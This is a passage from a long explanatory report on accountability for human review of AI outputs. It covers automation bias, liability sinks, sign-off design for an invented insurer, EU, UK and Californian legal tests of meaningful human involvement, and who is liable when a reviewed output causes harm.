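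The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots who flew with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Professionals who already take their duty seriously may gain little from signing another statement of responsibility.

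The students in Skitka's task could have caught every error, because they had gauges they knew to be accurate. Accountability gave them a reason to check those gauges, but it can't help a reviewer who has nothing reliable to check the work against. The best-known objections to personal accountability concern people in roughly that position.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system at the operator's expense.

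One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had tolerated faulty filters for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

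The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a more mixed case. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, and the stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected its own readings, and came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works properly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

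Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish infers that people are most likely to blame the operator straight after a publicised accident. A firm could conclude that it should finish investigating before it names anyone. Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept and studied public perceptions of blame rather than court judgments, so the cases can't show how often crumple zones occur.

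Researchers at the University of York call the same danger a "liability sink". According to Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, an operator can be blamed for AI outputs they did not create and may not understand. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply the warning to doctors, who could become legally liable for errors over which they had limited control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The nurse who was supposed to be the human in the loop gets the blame for not catching the error, while the provider disclaims responsibility for what happens downstream.

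The experiments and the accident studies conflict less than they seem to. Accountability can make people check more when they are able to check. When they aren't, it only exposes them to blame. So a firm has to meet the four conditions before it asks a reviewer to sign, and it has to find someone else to answer for whatever the reviewer cannot check.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

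One reply to Elish is to share responsibility among everyone who shaped the outcome. But when enough people contribute to a failure, it becomes hard to say who was responsible for it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Some writers see an advantage in this, since nobody is then blamed unfairly. Ryan and colleagues disagree, because an organisation that can't trace a failure can't learn from it.

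Their solution is to write out responsibilities before anything goes wrong, using statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission, and the statement specifies whether the responsibility is causal, moral, legal or part of a role. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a claim. The AI system is causally responsible for the draft letter. An employee who should have loaded the customer's documents is responsible for leaving one out, and the handler is responsible for releasing the letter. All three statements can be true at once, so one person's fault doesn't reduce anyone else's. Writing the statements early also exposes tasks that nobody has been assigned and tasks that two people each think the other is doing.

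Other papers describe similar schemes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms, describes a matrix that links the swarm's actions to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose four layers of accountability for language models: where the model and its data came from, how the application uses them, human oversight, and governance and redress. Their review of 122 studies found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Chaturvedi and colleagues present the layers as a synthesis of other work and have not validated them, so it is unknown whether the layers reduce errors or unfair blame.

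### Who answers for what

For the insurer, layered accountability could look like this:

| Role | Answers for | Needs the power to |
|---|---|---|
| Use owner, such as the head of claims | Using AI for these claims, and the time reviewers have | Stop the use or reduce the volume |
| Reviewer | The checks listed in the sign-off for one output | Correct, reject or escalate the draft |
| Approver | Decisions above the reviewer's limit | Reopen a case and overrule the reviewer |
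| Model owner | The system's measured error rate and its confidence threshold | Withdraw a version of the system |
| Data owner | Complete and current files reaching the system | Block a faulty source of data |

The third column matters as much as the second, because anyone who answers for something without the matching power could end up in the crumple zone. If an outside provider built the model, the model owner can't answer for how it works inside, but can answer for testing it on the insurer's own claims. Chaturvedi and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as an accountability decision in its own right, one that needs a written justification. A model owner who raises the threshold sends more drafts to review, which leaves reviewers less time for each one.

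The use owner needs to be senior enough to turn down a profitable use. A precedent is Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has required banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018 to name the senior managers who answer for particular areas of the business and to put each one's responsibilities in writing. This kind of duty suits the person who decides how a department uses AI better than the person who checks one letter.

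An approver adds little by rereading the same draft. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulation experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The approver could instead call the customer, or look only at the points the reviewer flagged as doubtful.

### A sample sign-off

Suppose the system drafts a letter refusing to pay for a water-damaged kitchen floor. The people and the claim below are invented.

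| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse claim 4417, for 2,400 euros. The policy excludes leaks that last longer than 14 days. |
| Output reviewed | Version 3 of the draft letter |
| Reviewer | M. Keller, claims handler, with authority to refuse claims of up to 5,000 euros |
| Checked | I read the policy in force on the date of the loss, the plumber's report and all nine photographs. The plumber found that the pipe had leaked for at least two months. The letter quotes the exclusion correctly and explains how to appeal. |
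| Changed | I deleted a sentence that accused the customer of neglect. Nothing in the file supported it. |
| Not checked | I did not inspect the house or speak to the plumber. I do not know whether the file contains everything the customer sent, or whether the system refuses too many claims of this kind. |
| Remaining doubt | The photographs do not show how long the pipe leaked. The decision depends on the plumber's report. |
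| Time spent | 24 minutes |
| Who answers for the rest | R. Osei, data owner, for the completeness of the file. L. Brandt, model owner, for the error rate on refusals. S. Marin, head of claims, for using AI on refusals and for the time allowed. |

If the plumber actually wrote "two days", Keller misread the report and should answer for the mistake. If the customer sent a second report that contradicted the first, and it never reached the file, Osei should answer for the mistake instead. An ordinary signature would make Keller look equally at fault in both cases.

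The "not checked" entry could become a list of excuses, so the firm has to set minimum checks that no reviewer may skip. For a refusal, these might include reading the source documents and confirming the exclusion. A reviewer who can't complete them escalates the case instead of signing. Reviewers should also have to enter something the draft doesn't contain, such as the plumber's estimate of how long the pipe leaked, because Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing what they wrote. The sign-off should cover only the version named in it. If the system rewrites the letter afterwards, someone has to review it again.

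All this takes time. If 50 of the insurer's 1,000 daily drafts are refusals and each needs 24 minutes, they take 20 hours a day, a third of the total for ten reviewers working six hours each. A short form would be enough for small payments, where an error costs little and is easy to reverse.

### Escalation and records

An instruction to escalate when in doubt is too vague to help reviewers. They need to know whom to contact, how soon that person must reply, and what happens to the claim in the meantime. If Keller can't tell how long the pipe leaked, the claim might go to the approver, who has one working day to answer. Meanwhile, the letter stays unsent and the customer is told about the delay. A recurring fault should go to the model owner, since correcting it one letter at a time leaves the cause in place.

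Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. An AI system that sounds certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. Banks offers this as a theory, without measurements, but counting informal conversations with colleagues or developers as part of review would be an easy precaution.

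The record of each case should contain the version of the draft, the documents the reviewer had on screen, and any changes with the reasons for them. This record can be used against a reviewer, but it can also help to show that the reviewer took reasonable care. Ryan and colleagues note that the written case safety engineers prepare for why a system is acceptably safe can later serve the same purpose. They also recommend a "just culture", in which people report mistakes without fear of blame. If the insurer uses its records mainly to find someone to discipline, handlers will probably admit to fewer doubts. The insurer can still treat a handler who missed a subtle error during a proper check differently from one who released 60 letters in ten minutes.

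### How targets undo a sign-off

A productivity target can penalise reviewers for refusing a draft, even if no manager does. Enrico Palmerino, chief executive of the accounting software company Botkeeper, told Accounting Today that correcting an AI system might take a user five, ten or 15 minutes, so people more often let the error go. Suppose each of the insurer's ten reviewers has to clear 100 drafts in six hours, and on average four are wrong. A reviewer who finds all four and spends 15 minutes correcting each has three minutes left to check each draft, instead of 3.6. A colleague who approves everything meets the target easily. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that under such pressure, routine acceptance becomes socially and cognitively rational and is not just a reviewer's bias.

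The insurer could count each corrected draft as five ordinary ones, because three minutes of checking plus 15 of correcting is 18 minutes, the same as five checks of 3.6 minutes. But reviewers could then meet the target by changing drafts that had nothing wrong with them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found this kind of problem in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions, while dynamic ones reduced overreliance on AI and improved people's results when working with it. It may be simpler to leave corrections and escalations out of the target and audit a sample of them.

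*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that reviewers are more likely to have the right intentions if their job is motivating and satisfying. Reviewers who check a hundred drafts a day, at 3.6 minutes each, are unlikely to find the work motivating or satisfying.

### What existing policies require

A KPMG executive told Accounting Today that every professional at the firm answers for the output of their AI assistants, while its Trusted AI Council tests the models, publishes report cards on them and checks a dashboard daily for improper use. As described, this comes fairly close to layered accountability. The description doesn't cover how long a review should take or what happens to someone who refuses to release an output.

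RSM can trace every AI output to a particular professional. If an AI system recommends compliance controls, the person using it reviews them first, then a senior colleague, then a manager, director or partner. Tax experts also check AI-drafted papers on tax positions. These reviews bring in more expertise, but they don't settle who answers for an error that three people approved. Nor does the firm's rule that a deliverable is the product of whoever creates it. Armanino, another accountancy firm, counts every user, developer and trainer as a human in the loop. Those are the right people to include, but the definition doesn't divide the work among them.

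Botkeeper, by contrast, began by having staff review every recommendation its software made, later reviewed only transactions with less than 99 per cent confidence, and finally stopped routine review. Palmerino says that the company still has human accountability and limits on what the software may do. Nobody at Botkeeper has to sign for the checks it dropped, but whether dropping them is safe depends on error rates that the article doesn't give.

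Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on its generative AI policy in August 2026. The winning text in the *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors are responsible for whatever they submit and should understand, review and test it. The policy encourages them to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. Anyone planning a large automated change should discuss it with the project first, and a person must remain accountable for the process.

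Debian (2026) officially counted 425 votes. A proposal to ban AI-assisted contributions needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" but lost to that option by 257 votes to 144. The winning text beat a stricter one by 203 votes to 148. The stricter text would have made contributors "solely accountable" and asked them to disclose substantial use of AI.

Smith (2026), in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*, recommends the policy as a practical model for companies. But Debian's contributors meet the conditions for fair accountability much more easily than most employees do. They choose what to submit, can read all the code and have no daily quota, so a contributor who doesn't understand a change can hold it back. A claims handler can't choose which drafts arrive, so an employer that copies Debian's rule would have to give its reviewers a comparable freedom to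 hold work back.

Even at Debian, the rule may not protect the people who check other contributors' work. Supporters of the ban argued that newcomers who submit AI output strain experienced reviewers unnecessarily, and that newcomers who depend on AI don't learn enough to replace those reviewers. Smith quotes Mitch Ashley, an industry analyst who approves of making reviewers responsible but warns that they are in short supply. The winning text requires prior discussion of bulk changes but doesn't limit how many ordinary changes a volunteer may have to read.

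## What the law accepts as real human review

A firm can write its own sign-off rules, but for some decisions the law also sets a standard for the reviewer. The EU AI Act requires certain AI systems to have human oversight as a safety feature, whether or not anyone complains about a decision. Data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision about them is made without a person taking a real part in it. A review can satisfy one of these laws and fail the other, and much office review falls under only one of them.

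### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on review apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers whom the deployer puts in charge of it. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges the provider to supply a system that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

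- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These are abilities, so a provider doesn't have to show that overseers catch any particular share of errors, and the article sets no minimum time for a case. The duty on automation bias is modest, given that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. But Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", with suitable interface tools. A provider whose screen hid the source documents would probably breach that requirement, even if it displayed warnings about bias.

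It is less clear how much power to override is enough. A handler who can release or block a drafted letter but can't correct the amount in it can still disregard the output, so the system may well comply.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system to spot banned fans, two people must each confirm a match before a steward turns anyone away. They must check separately because the second person might be swayed by the first one's answer. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and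 border forces are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could cover much of its use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define "support". A reviewer given three minutes for a ten-minute check could argue that the word includes time, but no court has ruled on the point because the duty does not yet apply.

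IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms often cite an organisational chart as proof that they have met this duty. A chart shows who has authority on paper, but not whether those people understand the system or have time to use their authority. A firm would do better to keep training records, workload figures and completed sign-offs.

A firm that sees itself as a deployer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, warns that this can happen when an employer uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, for instance by building an agent to sift CVs. The employer must then meet the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14, even though it may know little about how the model works.

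### Later deadlines and missing standards

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

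The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. A provider designing an override screen today therefore has the wording of Article 14 but no complete set of official standards to follow.

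The same regulation weakened a more general duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires the overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" competence and training. From December 2027, employers will therefore have to meet a stricter standard for staff who oversee their hiring software than for staff who use AI to draft newsletters.

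### Adding a reviewer does not lower the risk class

A human reviewer doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The class depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which a reviewer doesn't change. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire.

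It makes sense that appointing a human overseer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. If it did, the rules on the overseer's competence would no longer apply.

A person's role can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) of the act lets a provider exempt a system with a listed high-risk use if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission reads all four grounds narrowly. A system that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions only prepares the decision. The Commission says a system that recommends an outcome for the case plays "a decisive role", even if the official is free to disagree. The research on anchoring supports this distinction.

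Under the ground on patterns of decisions, an official must have finished an assessment before the system compares it with earlier decisions, and the system may not replace or influence that assessment "without proper human review". The Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must weigh the system's result together with whatever the official originally considered, and the system should flag a discrepancy and give information about it.

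This resembles the adversarial role that Afroogh and colleagues propose, but the exemption is much narrower. The system may flag a decision that differs from past ones, but it may not derive criteria from those past decisions and propose a new assessment. A system that generated arguments for the other side of a case would not be exempt.

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate, for example, their work performance, health, reliability or finances, so many of the tools that employers and lenders most want to use don't qualify. Data Protection Report notes that the draft exempts some software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews, but classifies tools that rank candidates as high-risk. A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking agent into small, harmless-looking steps, because the Commission would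 assess the linked steps as one system.

The draft leaves a surprising amount of insurance work out of the high-risk category. It treats risk assessment and pricing as high-risk in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. It also leaves out systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay, though it acknowledges that the outcome might affect a customer's enjoyment of the insurance. IAPP, by contrast, lists routing insurance claims alongside ranking job applicants as uses that need careful classification. If the Commission's reading stands, Articles 14 and 26 would protect someone whose application for essential public benefits went through an AI system, but not a customer whose home insurance claim was wrongly refused by a similar one.

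The guidelines are not final. The European Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. It did not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk duties, which may describe good oversight in more detail.

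### When a score is already the decision

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already applies and covers many reviewers whom the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

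Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a firm cannot escape Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve", even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also warn firms not to fabricate human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, when it found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating certain drivers' accounts.

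SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

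The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did. The judgment also means that a loan officer who nearly always follows the score might not make the result a human decision.

The court set no percentage for "strongly", and counting how often people follow a score would be a poor test. At the invented insurer, a careful reviewer would still accept about 97 per cent of the drafts, and a colleague who reads nothing would accept them all. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each person looked at and which drafts they changed.

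The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to White & Case, Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them when the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with four new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use special category data, such as health records. Article 22C requires firms to tell people about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

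The reform makes automation easier. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by Britain's data protection regulator, describes a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a system of safeguards. For most significant decisions that don't involve special category data, a British firm can therefore either have a person carry out a real review or openly automate the decision with safeguards. If the review is only a formality, the firm must still provide the safeguards.

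The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes criteria for real human review in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The firm should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO updated this text on 31 March 2026 as a draft for consultation, so the final criteria may differ.

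Many arrangements would fail because the human review comes at the wrong time. The person has to act before the firm applies the decision, while it can still change. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and an employee looks at a case only if the customer objects. That later review may provide a safeguard, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one. Designing the system doesn't count as human review either, because the designers finished their work before the customer applied.

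An ordinary workplace review can meet the standard. In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. Some automated results don't count as decisions at all. If a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to take, the shop has made the decision and its software only applies the rule.

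The invented insurer did best when its handlers checked only the 200 riskiest of its 1,000 daily drafts, but this way of saving money conflicts with the criteria. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, and it rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked cases get no such involvement. The insurer could still leave the other 800 drafts unread if it treated any significant decisions among them as automated and provided the safeguards. The random audits described earlier would measure the error rate but wouldn't change the legal status of the drafts outside the sample.

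### What the ICO found when employers said they reviewed

The ICO studied how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

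In a case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. The manager is told in training to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has the information, authority and training to review them and clicks the button.

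Two people who apply for the same job can therefore have different legal positions. The successful candidate gets a human decision, while the rejected one gets an automated decision and is entitled to the safeguards. A firm that describes its whole hiring process as "human-reviewed" is likely to overlook this difference. The rejected candidate also receives the least attention, despite having the most to lose from a wrong score.

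This finding casts doubt on what firms report about themselves. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. It also reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. It suggests that true use is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study also thought their systems retained human involvement. If firms in other industries make the same mistake, the real figure for automated decision-making could be much higher.

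The ICO's findings are better evidence that the failure is common than of exactly how common it is. The employers weren't a random sample of British business, and the ICO often inferred that managers were unlikely to read low-scoring applications. The ICO also cites a supporting survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

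Employers now have to give every candidate a real review or apply the safeguards to the decisions that don't get one. Reviewing every candidate could be expensive, because if 500 people apply and a fair reading takes six minutes, the manager needs 50 hours. Safeguards may cost less, but they require the employer to tell rejected candidates that software made the decision, which some employers might not want to do.

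### California's definition and the rules for US banks

California's privacy regulator has written a similar test into its rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

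This is close to the ICO's criteria, but it is part of a binding regulation. The reviewer must analyse the output and have the power to change it, so a manager who glances at a red score before rejecting a candidate would not meet the standard. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, which includes notifying people beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. The rules define significant decisions as those on financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and don't name insurance.

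US banking supervisors focus on the model rather than the individual decision. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who could get it changed. It listed incentives, competence and influence as the conditions for such a challenge. These conditions would apply equally well to a reviewer of individual outputs, especially the condition on incentives, which the European and Californian tests largely neglect.

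The new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that drafts letters to borrowers or an agent that collects their documents. It therefore sets no standard for how carefully bank staff should review AI-written drafts. A bank could apply the same principles voluntarily, and other laws on lending still apply.

### Testing a handler who approves 130 drafts a day

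The table compares the tests that apply to a person's review. The GDPR row includes the authorities' 2018 guidelines, and the UK row follows the ICO's draft.

| Test | Knowledge | Authority | Timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | While the system is in use; before any action on a biometric match | The system's automatic logs, for at least six months |
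| GDPR, Article 22 | Be competent and consider all relevant data | Change the decision | As part of making the decision | The degree and stage of human involvement, in the firm's impact assessment |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Understand the logic, limits and risks, and consider the relevant data | Alter the decision | Before the firm applies the decision | How the person was involved |
| California | Interpret the output and analyse it with other relevant information | Make or change the decision | As part of making the decision | None in the definition |

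None of these tests sets a minimum number of minutes. Suppose a handler at a home insurer has six hours for review in a working day and approves 130 AI-drafted decisions, which gives her about 2.8 minutes for each. On Lijo's curve, she would catch about 28 per cent of the errors. She has ten years' experience, understands the system's weaknesses and may change any draft for a claim of up to 5,000 euros. No letter goes out until she releases it.

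She has the knowledge and authority that every test requires, and she acts in time. It is less clear whether she really considers the relevant data. For a small claim with one invoice, 2.8 minutes may be enough, but the water-damage refusal described earlier took 24 minutes.

If ten of her 130 drafts are refusals of that kind and she gives each the full 24 minutes, she uses four of her six hours and has one minute left for each of the 120 approvals. Her refusals would probably count as human decisions under both the GDPR and UK law. Many of the approvals probably would not, especially where the system has offered less than the customer claimed and she hasn't opened the file to see why. If she divided her time equally among all 130 drafts, the refusals would be the ones at risk of not counting as human decisions.

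The insurer's records could decide the matter. A log that contains only her name and the time of each click would show 120 approvals in two hours, which is evidence against a real review. A month without an override would also count against her.

The AI Act wouldn't help her customers, because the Commission's draft places home insurance outside the high-risk class. If she handled applications for essential public benefits instead, Articles 14 and 26 would apply from December 2027. The provider might then meet its duty by giving her a clear screen and an override button, but the benefits office might still breach its own by giving her too little support to use them. California's rules wouldn't cover her insurance work either, because it isn't on their list of significant decisions.

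In Britain, the insurer could stop asking her to approve straightforward payments, treat them as automated and provide the safeguards. She could then spend the two hours on five difficult claims, or on offers below what the customer asked for. Claims that involve health data would need a separate legal basis. An insurer in the EU would also have to obtain each customer's explicit consent or show that automation was necessary for the insurance contract, which is open to dispute when handlers have always settled such claims. Customers who refused consent would still need a handler with enough time to read their files.

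## Who is liable when a reviewed output does harm

Suppose the plumber in the case of the water-damaged kitchen floor had written that the pipe leaked for two days, but the AI system misread this as two months. Keller released the refusal, and the customer did not get the 2,400 euros. The customer's simplest remedy is to sue the insurer for breach of contract. An insurer must pay a valid claim whoever or whatever misread the file, so the customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and Keller's sign-off is no defence.

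Fault matters more when a refusal does harm beyond the unpaid claim, as when a patient goes without an operation, or when the insurer wants someone else to bear the loss. The possible defendants are then the reviewer, the employer, its directors and the provider of the AI system.

### The reviewer and the employer

Anyone who sues Keller personally would normally have to prove negligence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in American law this generally means proving a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that would not have happened without the breach, and a close enough connection between the breach and the harm. The sign-off makes the breach easier to prove, because Keller recorded having read the report that contained the right answer. The duty is harder to prove, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award negligence damages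 for purely financial loss. A doctor who reviews treatment requests is therefore more exposed than a home insurance handler.

Fear of being sued may lead reviewers to record less. All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about relying too heavily on AI advice, which could amount to negligence. One also worried that documenting whether they accepted the advice could affect their liability.

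Most claimants would rather sue the employer than the reviewer, because the employer has more money. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The claimant still has to prove the employee's wrong, and a sign-off helps because it records who did what. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent exceeded the state's 60 per cent threshold for making one defendant liable for all the damages.

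If no one reviewed the output, a claimant may have no employee to blame. Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that in Britain and Canada, a company's liability outside contract comes from wrongs committed by people, except where liability is strict. An AI system doesn't count as an employee, so a company that removes its reviewers could be harder to sue for negligence than one that keeps them. Petrin thinks such gaps are rare, because claimants can usually trace the harm to a failure in choosing, testing or supervising the system. Someone suing the insurer, for example, could blame the managers who gave reviewers 3.6 minutes for each draft.

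### Lawsuits over nominal review

Patients have sued three large US health insurers, alleging that AI systems rejected requests on a large scale without adequate human review of each patient's situation. *Your Doctor's AI Is Listening* (2026), a blog post, lists the cases against Cigna in California, UnitedHealth in Minnesota and Humana in Kentucky. According to the complaint against Cigna, the company's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request.

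In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. The ruling suggests that a firm that promises customers a human decision may have to prove it provided one. A home insurer that advertises "every refusal reviewed by an expert" could face the same argument.

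### The directors

Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so a customer usually can't sue them over a refused claim. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if poor oversight has cost it a lot of money, but must prove much more than an ordinary mistake. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, they generally have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

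Petrin finds almost no court rulings on what directors must do about AI, and expects judgments against companies to help define those duties. A sign-off system would help directors show that they had set up a control, but it would help much less if they had received reports that reviewers approved thousands of drafts without overriding any.

### The provider and the new EU rules

A customer who sues the provider may be able to use product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective and caused the damage, not on whether its maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the directive requires defendants to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity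 makes proof excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It could therefore help a patient harmed by a diagnostic system, but not the customer whose claim was refused. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in a wider range of cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and, according to Bauer, has not proposed a replacement. The customer can therefore rely only on contract law and national rules on negligence.

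American claimants have few precedents to rely on. Guha and Mello, at Stanford, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software.

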